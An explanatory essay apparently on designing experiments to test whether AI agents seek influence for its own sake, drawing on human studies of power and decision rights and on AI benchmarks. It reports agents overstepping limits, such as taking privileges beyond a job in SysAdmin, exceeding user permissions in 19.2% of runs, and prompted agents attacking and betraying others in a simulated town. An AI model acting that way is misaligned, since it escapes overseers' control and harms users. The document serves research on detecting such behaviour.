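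Reporting only that the difference between 14.1 and 14.0 is not statistically significant would not be enough. With only 20 runs per group, the same means would give an interval of roughly −0.5 to 0.7, which is also not significant, yet the followers might be worth more than half a point. As *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) puts it, "with a small enough evaluation, nothing is detectable". With 10,000 runs per group, the interval would be about 0.07 to 0.13, so the difference would be statistically significant but still too small to matter by the experimenter's standard.

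The experimenter must choose the margin in advance, because a margin chosen afterward can always be made wide enough to fit the data. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculates its margins from its results, and notes that they rule out larger effects but do not establish equivalence. In one comparison the margin was 0.427 standard deviations, which the paper treats as inconclusive.

A margin of 0.3 points for 50 followers is strict on the invented board, since 50 followers would earn 25 points at the useful board's rate. But the first few followers might matter more than the rest, so it is worth repeating the check with four. The script also tests only the uses of followers that its programmer thought of, so the experimenter should repeat the check with the model under test, assigning it followers and disabling the recruit command. If the model scores clearly higher with followers than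 without, it has probably found a use for them that the designer missed.

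## How experiments on people isolate a taste for power and status

On a small invented board, an experimenter can remove every link between influence and the score. In ordinary life, power nearly always brings people something useful, so economists needed other ways to test whether people also enjoy power itself. One is to work out what a position of power is worth in money and see whether people give up more than that to keep it. Later experiments, which removed the useful things power brings, closely resemble the free and costly ticket boards.

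### Pricing the right to decide

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, asked whether people value making a decision beyond what it earns them. They paired students in Zurich, made one student in each pair the "principal" and the other the partner, and gave each pair a project that could succeed or fail. Whoever held the decision right chose between two versions of the project, which usually favoured different members of the pair, and chose an effort level that set the percentage chance of success. Effort reduced that person's points but not the other's. The principal held the right at first but could pass it to the partner.

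Each principal named the lowest effort from her partner at which she would hand over the decision. The partner chose an effort without knowing this minimum, and took over if the effort reached it. The principal did best to name the effort at which she was indifferent between keeping the decision and delegating it, because a lower minimum could make her delegate on terms she disliked, and a higher one could make her keep the decision when she would rather have delegated. Asking only whether she would delegate would have revealed little, because her answer would depend on how hard she expected the partner to work.

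In one of the games, success paid the principal 220 points under her preferred version and 190 under her partner's. Failure paid 100 points, and an effort of *E* cost *E*²/100 points. Suppose that an invented principal chooses an effort of 50 for herself and a minimum of 60 for her partner. These choices imply two lotteries:

| | If the project succeeds | If it fails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
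| She keeps the decision | 195 points (50% chance) | 75 points (50% chance) | 135 |
| Her partner decides, at the minimum effort | 190 points (60% chance) | 100 points (40% chance) | 154 |

She treats deciding herself and delegating as equally good, although delegating would earn her 19 points more on average. This does not yet show that she enjoys deciding, because she might, for example, dislike risk or care about what her partner earns.

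To allow for this, Bartling and colleagues had the principals value the same lotteries again later in the session, outside the game. The new instructions did not mention delegation or reveal that the lotteries came from the principals' own choices. They did show what another participant would earn, so any concern for other people's earnings could still affect the valuations. For each lottery, the principal stated the smallest sure payment she would accept in its place, known as its certainty equivalent. The computer then drew a payment at random. She received that payment if it was at least as large as the amount she had stated, and otherwise she played the lottery, so she had no reason to overstate or understate its value. The value of the decision right is the gap between the two answers:

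intrinsic value = CE(delegation lottery) − CE(control lottery)

Here CE is the certainty equivalent, and the control lottery is the one that results from keeping the decision. Suppose that, outside the game, the invented principal values the control lottery at 126 points and the delegation lottery at 147. Inside the game she was indifferent between them, so keeping the decision must have been worth about 21 points to her in itself, a premium of 16.7% over the control lottery's value.

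The average premium among the 69 real principals, each of whom played ten games, was also 16.7%. On average across the games, 83% of them put a positive value on the decision right and 16% a negative one. When all the payoffs doubled, the value of the right roughly doubled too, so principals were not just adding a small fixed amount for being in charge. The value was lowest in the games where the principal's interests conflicted most with the partner's, which suggests that principals were not paying for the pleasure of overruling someone.

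Bartling and colleagues also checked two other explanations. One was that people sometimes think they can influence chance events, but 91% of the principals would pay nothing to roll the dice themselves. The other was that people tend to demand extra for giving up something they already have, but the principals who disliked losses most did not show larger premiums.

### Freedom, power and interference

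A principal who keeps the decision has power over her partner, and she also determines her own pay and avoids depending on someone else's choice. Bartling and colleagues could not tell how much each of these contributed to the premium, so their result shows a taste for deciding, but not necessarily a taste for power.

In *Decision Rights*, Neri and Rommeswinkel (2018) tried to separate the possible motives. An earlier version of the paper, *Freedom, Power and Interference*, explains the terms in its title with an example. John will choose the film that he and his siblings watch on Sunday. He has freedom because his taste determines what he sees, and power because it determines what his siblings see. He is also safe from interference because their tastes do not affect what he sees. If the cinema is showing only one film, John loses his freedom and power, but his siblings still cannot interfere.

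In the experiment, 244 students in Cologne worked in pairs. One member of each pair, the bidder, offered between 0 and 100 points for the right to choose a card. The computer then drew a price. If the bid was at least as high as the price, the bidder paid the price and chose from one box of cards. Otherwise the partner chose from another box, and the bidder paid nothing. Each card carried one colour for the bidder and one for the partner, and green paid more than red. Neither player could see the other's colours.

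Suppose green pays the bidder 75 points and red pays 25. A bidder with the right to choose can be sure of getting 75. If the partner chooses, the bidder gets green half the time, for an average of 50. The right is therefore worth 25 points to someone who cares only about average earnings. Neri and Rommeswinkel varied what else it provided:

| Version of the card game | Freedom | Power | Safety from interference |
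|---|---|---|---|
| Two cards, which pay the partner different amounts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two cards, which pay the partner the same | Yes | No | Yes |
| One card, which is always green for the bidder | No | No | Yes |

Separate lottery questions measured how much each bidder disliked risk. Even after adjusting for that dislike, bids were too high by about 20% of the difference between the green and red payoffs. Power seems to explain little of this excess, since bids did not differ significantly between rounds with and without power when the bidder's own payoffs were the same. The excess was also about as large with one card as with two, so freedom does not seem to have added much either.

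Neri and Rommeswinkel then checked which motive best fitted each person's bids. In the one-card game, a dislike of interference fitted best for 77% of bidders. In the two-card games, where this dislike cannot be distinguished from a liking for freedom, one or the other fitted best for 56%. A liking for power fitted best for only 5% to 8%. This suggests that many of the principals in Zurich may have kept decisions for themselves because they did not want someone else to interfere.

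However, the experiment may have underestimated the taste for power. Bidders could not see which card their partners preferred, so they could affect a partner's pay but not deliberately raise or lower it. This kept kindness and spite out of the results, but someone who enjoys power may not enjoy using it without knowing its effect. The estimate for interference comes from comparing the card game with the lottery questions, so it could also include the effect of any other difference between them.

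### Paying to set another person's pay

Pikulina and Tergiman (2019), in *Preferences for Power*, designed a game in which freedom and interference play no part. Only one player, the decider, made choices. Both players received $12.30 by default, but the decider could buy the power to set the other player's pay anywhere from $0 to $16.30. The price varied by round, from a 25-cent bonus for taking the power to a $2 charge. The decider's own pay depended only on whether she took the power and at what price.

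A generous person might pay in this game just to make the other player richer. To identify such people, Pikulina and Tergiman later offered the deciders the results of their own choices as ready-made options. Suppose a decider pays $1 and gives the other player $10, which leaves her with $11.30. In the second part, she chooses between that result and $12.30 for each of them. She should pick the first result again if she had paid because she wanted it, so if she now prefers $12.30 each, she must have paid for the chance to choose.

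Pikulina and Tergiman tested 288 students at Pennsylvania State University as deciders. In 55% of the cases in which students had paid for the power to decide a result, they rejected the same result when it was offered without that power. Of the 178 students whose choices followed a consistent pattern, 27.5% would pay for power but not for the result. Another 4.5% would pay something for the result and more for the power, so about a third liked power. Nearly half would pay for neither.

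The students who would pay only for power gave up as much as $1.08 on average, or almost 9% of their pay. They didn't seem to care much about how they used that power. Their gifts averaged $9.91, less than the other player would have received by default, and varied widely from round to round. Students who cared about the result gave $16.04 on average, close to the maximum.

Charging for the power was important because 81% of the students took it when it was free, but only a third liked it enough to pay. Since students might also pay just to have something to do, Pikulina and Tergiman made those who declined the power type a few characters.

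They also ran versions of the game that changed what the power was like. In one, the money went to a charity instead of another player. The range of choices was the same, but almost nobody paid for power alone. The charity served a similar purpose to the badge on the invented ticket board, because it offered the pleasure of choosing without a person to have power over. In another version, players who paid had a computer pick the other player's pay at random. Again, the group that liked power almost disappeared. This supports the suspicion that Neri and Rommeswinkel found little taste for power because their bidders had to use it blindly.

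Deciders who declined to pay still had some power, since they had settled on $12.30 for the other player. Gomez-Martinez and Herz (2025), in *Who wants Power?*, compared having power with having none. They recruited 1,800 people online in six countries and asked them to divide points between two strangers, which did not affect the participants' own earnings. One option gave each stranger 2,000 points, and the second gave 3,000 to one stranger and a varying amount to the other. A computer adjusted that amount over ten rounds to find the amount at which the participant had no preference between the options.

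Suppose a participant is indifferent between the two divisions when the second stranger gets 1,800 points. She then sees the same two divisions for a new pair of strangers, and can either choose between them herself or leave the choice to someone else. She considers both divisions equally good, so she has no reason to care which one the other person would pick. If she still gives up some of her own points to make the choice, she does so for the sake of choosing itself.

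Gomez-Martinez and Herz could find such a point of indifference for 1,514 people. Of these, 41.4% would give up points to choose, 39.8% put no value on choosing, and 18.8% would give up points to avoid it. Those who liked power gave up 8.2% of their 2,000 points on average. The average across everyone was only 2.5%, because it included people who disliked power or did not care about it. The average can therefore be low even when many people have a clear taste for power.

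The method depends on finding the right point of indifference. If the computer's estimate is wrong, the participant prefers one of the divisions and so has an ordinary reason to want to choose. Such errors probably explain little of the result. The average person would give up 49.9 points to choose, and this fell only to 43.9 among the 1,005 people whose first-step answers were completely consistent. The measure also predicted opinions outside the game. People who would give up more points for power tended to put less weight on equality and to have a better opinion of army rule.

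### Power over worthless points

An experimenter can also make the outcome worthless instead of balancing two outcomes. *The Allures of Power* (Gidseg, 2025) builds on Pikulina and Tergiman's game but lets people choose how much power to buy. Both players started with $12.30, and the decider could spend up to $2 on power. In one round, each dollar she spent let her raise or lower her partner's earnings by up to $2, so spending $1 let her set them anywhere between $10.30 and $14.30.

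In a companion game, the same spending bought participants control over a partner's points. The points had no cash value, and the computer only displayed them at the end. Anyone who cared only about how much money each player received had no reason to buy this control, yet many participants bought as much power over the points as over the money.

Participants also often bought power they did not use. Someone who spends $1 in the round above and then raises her partner's earnings by 50 cents could have done the same for 25 cents, so the other 75 cents bought only options she left unused. Participants chose their partner's earnings right after buying the power and learned nothing new in between, so they had little reason to buy extra options in case they became useful.

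In the money game, 28% of participants bought power repeatedly and never lowered their partners' earnings, while 10% bought it repeatedly and never raised them. The largest group, at 37%, raised earnings in some rounds and lowered them in others, and also bought the most unused power. The remaining 24% bought power once at most. Among the people who only lowered earnings, those who played the money game first bought much less power over points. The effect on their partners' money seems to have been part of the appeal for them.

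The points game is the closest human equivalent to the costly ticket board, because people gave up real money for control that was of no use to them. However, it did not include a decoy, such as control over points that belonged to nobody. Someone who simply likes changing numbers on a screen might have bought that too. The charity version of Pikulina and Tergiman's game suggests that few people pay just to have a choice, but the choice in that version affected real money.

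### Status with no prize

People may also want to rank above others, whether or not this lets them influence anyone. In 2004, Bernardo Huberman, Christoph Loch and Ayse Önçüler reported that people gave up money for a higher rank that carried no prize. Gary Charness, David Masclet and Marie Claire Villeval found in 2014 that people would also pay to improve a rank that carried no prize.

A desire for status can be hard to distinguish from a desire for power. Pikulina and Tergiman mention the 2014 experiment among several in which many people gave up some of their own earnings to reduce other people's. They argue that someone who enjoys power may look spiteful if the only power on offer is the power to harm. The same person could seem to want status, since reducing other people's earnings also improves one's rank. Pikulina and Tergiman also let participants raise other people's earnings, which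 helps to distinguish these motives because a person who pays to make someone else richer than herself is probably not doing it for rank.

A desire for status can also be mistaken for a desire for power, and Neri and Rommeswinkel suspect this may happen in politics. Gidseg tested a related idea by varying what the partners learned. Some partners saw the decider's instructions and her choice, while others learned only that somebody had influenced their earnings. This made no difference to how much power deciders bought, so they do not seem to have been paying for recognition. But the partner was a stranger in a later session, and recognition by one stranger is a very weak form of status.

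On the invented ticket board, followers could bring status as well as influence, since a high follower count might look like a sign of success. To separate the two, an experimenter could run one version where the count is visible but followers cannot vote, and another where followers can vote but the count is hidden. An agent that recruits followers only when the count is visible is probably seeking something other than influence.

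### What carries over to AI agents

Of the methods used with people, pricing is the easiest to apply to AI agents. On the costly board, an experimenter can raise the price of a follower step by step to see when the agent stops recruiting. Some people would pay to avoid power, so a negative price, which gives the agent a bonus for recruiting, is also worth including. An agent that turns down the bonus may dislike influence, or may think recruiting is against the rules.

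Holding the outcome fixed also works, with some changes. Suppose the agent gives up one point to recruit a follower, whose vote lets it change the board's next discussion topic from printers to passwords, and finishes with 19 points. In separate runs, the experimenter can then let the agent choose between two ready-made results, 19 points with passwords as the topic or 20 points with printers. If the agent usually takes the 20 points, it probably did not recruit for the sake of the topic. Language models' choices often vary from run to run, so the experimenter should compare how often the agent makes each choice over many runs rather than rely on a single reversal.

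The students in Zurich took home 75 Swiss francs on average, so the points they gave up were worth something to them, but a language model's score may be only a number in its prompt. If the model does not care about the score, it gives up nothing by losing a point, and its recruiting on the board where recruiting loses points is weak evidence of how much it values followers. One check is to deduct a point for each badge too. If the agent collects badges when there is no deduction and stops when there is one, the score matters to it at least a little.

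The percentages also mean different things for people and models. When 27.5% of students pay for power alone, the natural reading is that some people have this taste and others do not. A single model that recruits in 27.5% of its runs may instead have a weak tendency that shows up at random, or it may understand the instructions differently from run to run.

The lottery method assumes that the participant's other tastes stay the same between the two parts of the experiment. This is reasonable for a student who completes both parts in one afternoon, though even then the principals' premiums were only moderately consistent across games. It is much riskier for a language model, because one added sentence in the shared-pool game made Claude Haiku 4.5 almost stop contributing. An experimenter using the lottery method should therefore have the model value the same lottery in both wordings, with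 no decision right at stake in either. If the model answers 126 points in one wording and 147 in the other, the wording alone has produced a premium as large as the one in Zurich.

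## Opportunities that cost nothing and earn nothing

In the free version of the invented ticket board, recruiting a follower neither raises nor lowers the score. Even an agent with a weak liking for influence has no reason to hold back, so this version should detect motives that a score penalty would hide. But it will also pick up curiosity, politeness and habit. Similarly, many of Pikulina and Tergiman's students took power when it was free but would not pay for it. Another problem is that small details of a free offer can greatly change how language models respond.

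### How to present the offer

The designer first has to decide where the agent will come across the offer. The recruit command could be in the list of tools the agent sees at the start, or another agent could send a message asking to become a follower. The message is harder to overlook, but a model trained to be helpful may accept simply because it was asked.

In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026), agents in small groups spent ten rounds sharing out points and then had a free chance to move to a richer group. They did not move on their own initiative, but many agents running on the weaker models joined when the richer group invited them. An invitation on the ticket board could similarly raise uptake even if the agent had no interest in influence, so it is safer to put the command in the tool list and make it no more prominent than the others.

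The wording of the task also affects how agents behave. In Chen's main experiment, agents divided ten points between a member of their own group and a member of another. The group names were arbitrary, and in the basic version the agent could not keep any points. Given only the group labels, most of the 15 OpenAI models strongly favoured their own side, typically giving it about eight points and the other side two. Across four wordings of the same task, the gap between the two sides shifted by three to five points. Replacing "group" with "team" led two models to give everything to their own side.

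Chen's prompt told agents, "you receive nothing either way." When Chen deleted that sentence, the share of all-or-nothing splits fell from more than half to 25%. Chen attributes this to the model acting out its group membership when it has nothing at stake in the choice. The result is a particular problem for tests of useless influence, because the ticket prompt needs a very similar sentence. Without one, the agent could assume that followers might be useful. The best compromise is to keep the sentence neutral and try several wordings. If uptake jumps from 10% to 60% when "recruit" becomes "add follower", it depends too much on wording to be good evidence of the agent's motives.

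Chen also ran a version in which agents could keep points for themselves, and the gap due to the label fell from a median of about six points to about two. This is a good reason to be cautious about anything a model does when it gives up nothing by doing it. However, the new option changed two things, because agents now had to give up points they could have kept, and they also had something else to do with the points. Not every model had the problem either, since GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 split the points almost evenly even when they couldn't keep any.

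Finally, the designer has to choose what happens if the agent does nothing. On the ordinary board, an agent that ignores the recruit command gains no followers. In another version, the agent could gain followers automatically unless it used a "decline" command. The table shows what four invented agents would do.

| Invented agent | Must act to gain followers | Must act to refuse them |
|---|---|---|
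| Wants followers | Gains them | Keeps them |
| Avoids followers | Gains none | Refuses them |
| Ignores everything except the tickets | Gains none | Keeps them |
| Uses every command it sees | Gains them | Refuses them |

With only the first version, the experimenter could not distinguish an agent that wants followers from one that uses every command, and with only the second, from one that never noticed the followers. Running both versions separates all four. A forced yes-or-no question would make accepting and refusing equally easy, but it would also draw attention to the followers and hint at the purpose of the test.

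### The decoy option

Real agents will rarely fit neatly into one row of the table. An agent might use most of the commands it sees and also slightly prefer gaining followers. The decoy option measures how much uptake comes from the general habit of using commands.

On the invented board, the decoy is a command that collects a badge. To make the comparison fair, the badge command should appear in the same place as the recruit command, with a description of the same length and the same limit on uses. If the board displays a follower count after each recruitment, it should display a badge count too. The simplest design puts only one of the two commands in each run. With both present, an agent that tries everything will use both, and time spent on one may leave less time for the other.

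Suppose that the agent recruits in 40 runs out of 100, and collects badges in 35 out of another 100. The difference is 5 percentage points, and its uncertainty is

95% interval = 0.05 ± 1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60/100 + 0.35 × 0.65/100) ≈ −0.08 to 0.18

The interval includes zero, so these runs provide little evidence that the agent cares about followers in particular. If it had collected badges in only 10 runs, the difference would be 30 points, with an interval of 19 to 41. The agent recruits equally often in both cases, so the recruiting rate alone is not enough to distinguish them.

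The result also depends on the decoy. A badge looks like a prize, and an agent that has learned to pursue prizes may collect enough badges to hide a real interest in followers. With a very dull decoy, such as a command that changes the colour of the board's heading, an agent may seem interested in followers only because almost any other command would seem more worthwhile than the decoy. Using several decoys is therefore safer than using one.

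### Extra privileges in SysAdmin

No experiment published in 2026 seems to have offered agents followers or allies that bring them no benefit. *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (2026) lets agents add and drop partners in a network, but partners can pay each other, so each new tie affects what the agent earns. The closest evidence is about privileges and resources.

*SysAdmin* puts a model in charge of a sandboxed Linux computer and assigns it maintenance jobs. For each job, the researchers defined the minimum privileges and resources it requires, and anything the agent took beyond that could count as power-seeking. One job is to create an account called "auditor" that can only read log files. An agent that also gave itself passwordless administrator rights would have taken more than it needed.

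Seven models each did a series of ten consecutive jobs ten times in each of four conditions, for a total of 2,800 jobs. The conditions followed a 2×2 design, in which the researchers included or omitted each of two additions to the prompt. One was a threat to terminate the agent if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests, and the other was a warning that reviewers would look for shortcuts.

Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged the results and flagged 51 jobs, or 1.82%. It flagged 14 in the condition with neither addition, 7 with the threat alone, and 15 in each of the other two, which is too few to tell whether the additions made a difference. Human reviewers then read the 51 flagged jobs and upheld 40 of the flags. To allow for the judge's mistakes, the researchers used the formula

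corrected rate = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

Here *p* is the share of jobs that the judge flagged, *q*₀ is the share of innocent jobs that it correctly cleared, and *q*₁ is the share of real cases that it caught. The judge cleared 2,749 of 2,760 innocent jobs, so *q*₀ is 0.996. The researchers took *q*₁ to be 1, meaning that the judge missed nothing. The corrected rate across all models is then

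(0.0182 + 0.996 − 1) / 0.996 ≈ 0.014

or 1.4%, which is simply the 40 upheld cases divided by 2,800. The rates for individual models ranged from zero to about 5.6%.

| Model | Jobs flagged out of 400 | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | 5.56% |
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 1.54% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 1.03% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 0.78% |
| Grok 4 | 5 | 0.78% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3 | 0.28% |
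| Grok 4 Fast | 0 | 0.00% |

The assumption that the judge missed nothing matters because even a small miss rate could add noticeably to the total of 40. The reviewers read 51 unflagged jobs and found no missed cases, then read some more and found none there either. But finding none in 51 is still compatible with a miss rate of almost 6%, which would mean about 150 missed cases among the 2,749 unflagged jobs. The additional reading makes such a high rate less likely.

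The researchers also tested the judge by instructing Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire additional privileges and expand its role. The judge flagged all 40 runs, so it can evidently detect blatant cases, although an agent that seeks power because it was told to is not seeking it for its own sake.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's high rate is partly due to confusion. The prompt listed the names of all ten jobs, but the agent was supposed to wait for instructions before each one. Gemini repeatedly treated the list as permission to keep working. In one run, it fixed a set of scripts and then analysed a log file without being asked. In another, it finished its job and then installed two programs for a data pipeline it had made up. The researchers regarded some of this behaviour as hallucination but did not separate it out in the scores. The false-alarm correction doesn't solve the problem either, because it assumes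 the same false-alarm rate for every model. If all 11 rejected flags were Gemini 2.5 Pro's, its rate would be 13 out of 400, or 3.25%.

A useful decoy would have been unrequested work that brings no extra privileges, such as tidying a folder. The researchers could have compared how often a model did this with how often it did unrequested work that does bring extra privileges. If it did both equally often, the natural explanation would be that it does too much in general. Gemini's log analysis is much closer to tidying a folder than to taking control of a computer.

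In other flagged cases, the agent's reasons came from the job or the prompt. When threatened with termination, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes went back to jobs it had failed and openly explained that it wanted to get its pass rate above 70%. The judge flagged 8.7% of the jobs that took 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1.0% of those that took five or fewer. A struggling agent may take extra privileges to get the job done, or may just become confused. Grok 4 Fast, which was never flagged, tended to give up on hard jobs after four or five turns.

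Extra power was useful in these jobs, so *SysAdmin* measures how often agents take more than a job requires, not why they take it. A low rate is still reassuring about these models in this setting, because an agent that strongly wanted power would probably have taken extra power more often.

Agents can overstep much more often in other settings. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) tests whether agents stay within the permissions a user has given them, under pressures based on real incidents. Across 6,864 runs with four models, the agents exceeded their permissions 19.2% of the time. Benign pressures led to more overstepping than malicious instructions planted in the agents' material did. The two benchmarks count different things, so the difference in their rates does not show that one group of models is more inclined to seek power. An agent can exceed its permissions without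 gaining power, and an agent under pressure to finish a job has an obvious reason to exceed them.

### Surplus wealth in a simulated town

*Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that could gain wealth and power at each other's expense. In its simulation, CIVA, 25 agents live in a town with three factories. Each agent starts with seven to nine units of cash and must spend about one unit a day to survive. It can earn more by working in a factory, and can also send gifts, attack other agents or try to merge factories. A successful attack removes the victim from the town and gives its cash to the attacker.

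Zhang and colleagues used prompts to give the agents different values. One prompt told them to value control of resources and people, and to pursue "authority, dominance, and influence". Another told them to reject power and treat others as equals. They used similar pairs of prompts for nine other values, such as tradition and benevolence. All the agents in the main experiments ran on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model.

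GPT-5 then read the logs and counted several kinds of behaviour. It labelled an action as power-seeking if the main aim was to gain control, influence or surplus resources "beyond what is required for short-term survival". Actions to avoid immediate starvation counted as self-preservation instead. The researchers checked 30 sections of the annotated logs and found no errors.

The prompt to value power increased power-seeking and betrayal more than any other prompt. Betrayal had a correlation of 0.87 with this prompt and −0.87 with the prompt to reject power. The town's population was also persistently smaller when agents valued power. However, agents that rejected power were so concerned with equality that they had little incentive to expand, and the population continued to decline.

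These results say little about seeking influence for its own sake, because surplus cash is very useful in CIVA. The chance that an attack succeeds depends on the difference in cash between the two agents:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*))

where *d* is the attacker's cash minus the target's. Between equals, the chance is 50%. If the target has two units more than the attacker, it falls to 12%. Two spare units therefore provide a lot of protection, even if the agent does not need them for food this week. The prompt explained to every agent that having more cash would make it stronger.

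An agent's notes can also mix the two motives that GPT-5 had to separate. In one example that Zhang and colleagues present as power-seeking, an agent planned to attack two poorer residents because their cash could "bolster my influence and ensure survival". A better test of surplus-seeking would be to tell agents that the town closes tonight and that nobody can attack them before then. More cash would then be useless, just as followers are on the free ticket board.

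The researchers also assigned the agents' values in CIVA. The prompt told agents to stay "fully in character", so an agent that sought power after being told to value it was following instructions. On a questionnaire about values, the same prompt raised GPT-4o's score for power from 3.2 to almost 6 out of 6. This fits the idea that agents may seek influence because they are playing a character, but it does not show how much influence a model would seek without an assigned character.

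### Socialising without a task

An agent might also recruit followers on a message board because it tends to socialise. Before treating such recruiting as evidence of interest in influence, it helps to know how much contact agents seek when they have no task.

Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, put 50 agents in a social world and gave them no goal. Each had a persona and a memory that it wrote for itself. The agents could post publicly, follow one another, send private messages or talk in groups. They could stop, but the system woke them after half an hour of inactivity. The researchers ran this world ten times from the same starting point, using an open Qwen model.

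In the first hours, nearly all the agents were in contact with others, but most pairs then stopped communicating and seldom started again. Alisch and colleagues counted a relationship as lasting if the pair had contact in at least seven consecutive hours, and the average agent had 3.2 lasting partners out of a possible 49. An agent that wanted the largest possible network would presumably have kept adding contacts, and these agents did not.

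The amount of contact varied greatly with the model. In single runs of the same world, agents based on Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 39 lasting partners, and those based on GLM-4.5-Air averaged 23. Personas also mattered, as agents running on the original Qwen model had about 13 with a different set of personas. These numbers overstate how much the agents talked, because reading another agent's post also counted as contact. Still, a model that keeps in touch with most of its neighbours when it has nothing to do could easily recruit more followers on the ticket board than one that keeps in touch with three.

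Contact could also continue for a long time. Late in a related world, Alisch and colleagues let the agents carry on for another 24 hours under each of three conditions. Each time, 46 active agents sent between 2,022 and 2,530 messages, or roughly 50 each. That world also included an extra agent with a strongly authoritarian persona. It had already gone silent, and when left unchanged it did nothing on any of the platforms for the whole 24 hours. This is only one agent, but it is a reason not to guess an agent's behavior from its persona, for example by assuming that an authoritarian one will seek a following.

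Chirper.ai, a social network similar to X but populated by AI agents, provides evidence on a much larger scale. Hashemi and Macy (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, analysed 7 million posts by 32,000 agents over about a year. At each step, the site prompted an agent to choose from a list of actions that included posting, replying, liking, and following or unfollowing others. Most agents had a personality written into their first prompt, but 4,805 did not. Even these agents' posts became more similar to those of their connections over time, so they seem to have influenced one another without an assigned personality.

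On Chirper.ai, 42.8% of follow links were mutual, which is comparable to human social networks. An unusually large number of agents had between 10 and 25 connections. Earlier research on human platforms attributed similar spikes to automated following by bots. An agent choosing from a list will probably choose "follow" now and then even if it has no particular interest in following. The badge is meant to solve the same problem on the ticket board.

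When a Chirper follows another agent, it gives that agent an audience, but it gains influence itself only if the other agent follows back or pays attention to its posts. Some of the two-way links may come from agents following others in the hope of being followed back. Mutual interest could produce the same links, since agents were about 1.9 times as likely to follow similar agents as random ones. Neither Chirper.ai nor the world of 50 agents offered a clear choice between influence and company alone.

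Agents can also gain influence without seeking it. In *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026), groups of different models played naming games, in which they had to settle on a shared label although no label was correct. The groups settled on the label that the stronger model preferred. The paper explains this by saying that larger models stick more strongly to whichever label is most common in their memory. On the ticket board, a strong model could therefore steer the others just by being consistent, and that wouldn't be evidence of whether it would use a recruit command.

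The invented board could include a second decoy, a command that adds a "contact", to separate an interest in influence from an interest in connecting with other agents. Contacts would appear in a list, like followers, but would have no vote. Suppose an agent collects badges in 10% of runs, adds contacts in 38% and recruits followers in 40%. Because it adds contacts almost as often as it recruits followers, nearly all of its interest in followers seems to be in connecting with other agents, whether or not they have a vote. Comparing followers only with badges would instead suggest a strong interest in influence.

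## Opportunities that cost task performance

In one version of the invented ticket board, each follower lowers the agent's score. This penalty filters out idle use, because an agent that was only trying out commands has a reason to stop, while an agent that values followers may continue.

A test in which gaining followers always means a large loss of task performance would also fail to detect a weak interest in followers. The experimenter therefore needs to offer followers at several levels of loss, some of them very small, and to measure performance in units fine enough to set those levels.

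### Choosing a currency

Points are the easiest measure of task performance to use, because the experimenter can deduct any fraction of a point and compare it directly with the points the task awards. Language models also seem to pursue points. In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling, Street and colleagues, 2024), nine models played a game in which some choices earned more points than others. When the game involved no pain or pleasure, every model picked the highest-scoring option in all 50 runs. However, the prompt told them to maximise their score, so the result may reflect instruction-following more than any preference for points.

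Making the agent spend a turn to recruit each follower is more natural, since recruiting on a real message board would take time away from work. But losing a turn only hurts task performance if the agent needs that turn for the task. Suppose the invented agent has 25 turns to sort 20 tickets, one per turn. It can recruit five followers and still sort every ticket, but recruiting a sixth leaves one ticket unsorted. With exactly 20 turns, every follower leaves a ticket unsorted, and the test can't make the loss smaller, such as a tenth of a ticket.

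Testers can vary how much the agent gives up in smaller steps by using tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write. However, an agent cannot easily keep count of its tokens unless the board displays a running total. It also uses tokens when it thinks about recruiting and decides against it, so an agent that declines may use almost as many as one that accepts.

Missed deadlines are probably the worst kind of performance loss to use in these tests. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked agents to work on tasks for a set time, from about a minute to 60 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was typically off by a factor of only 1.2, but Anthropic's Fable 5.1 was off by a factor of 2.9, although both could look up the time. When asked to work 16 times longer on the same task, Fable worked only 1.9 times longer. In a separate test, the agents' estimates of how long a finished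 run had taken became much worse when the researchers removed the time cues. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) similarly found that negotiation outcomes changed when agents received updates on the time instead of only being told the total at the start.

An agent that recruits until it misses a deadline may have lost track of time. Even with a clock on display, the loss it expects from recruiting would depend on its guess about the risk. If missing the deadline forfeits all 20 points and recruiting a follower adds a 5% risk of missing it, the agent loses one point on average. An agent that puts the risk at 1% would expect to lose only 0.2 points.

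For these reasons, points are the best thing for the agent to give up in the main test. Repeating the test at one or two levels of loss, with the agent giving up turns instead of points, would then show whether the result depends on what it gives up.

### Stating the price in advance

An agent's choice to recruit a follower shows how much it values having one only if it knows the deduction beforehand. If the board announces the deduction afterwards, the agent makes its first recruitment without knowing it will lose points, and only later recruitments count as evidence. The prompt should therefore state the deduction at the start, in the same neutral way as the other scoring rules. The deduction should also be certain, because otherwise the result depends partly on the agent's attitude to risk.

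A model may keep choosing an option it prefers even after learning that it costs more. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) let three Claude models move between four rooms of letters. After reading four letters, a model learned that entering a room would now cost coins, and the prices stayed visible from then on. The room about topics the model had said it liked cost 20 coins, a room full of criticism cost 2, and the rooms with coding problems and repetitive tasks cost 10 each. Claude Opus 4 still read the most letters in its preferred room, an average of 6.0 per session compared with 4.0 in the cheapest one.

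This result may not show that the models were willing to pay ten times as much for a favourite subject, because they may have had no reason to save their coins. Each had received 200 coins without being told what they were for, a problem that Tagliabue and Dung raise themselves. The models also misunderstood the prices. Opus 4 sometimes behaved as if it had run out of coins when it had plenty left, and Claude Sonnet 4 did not realise that it could keep reading after paying to enter once. Sonnet 4 sometimes paid to enter its favourite room, left without reading anything and then paid again.

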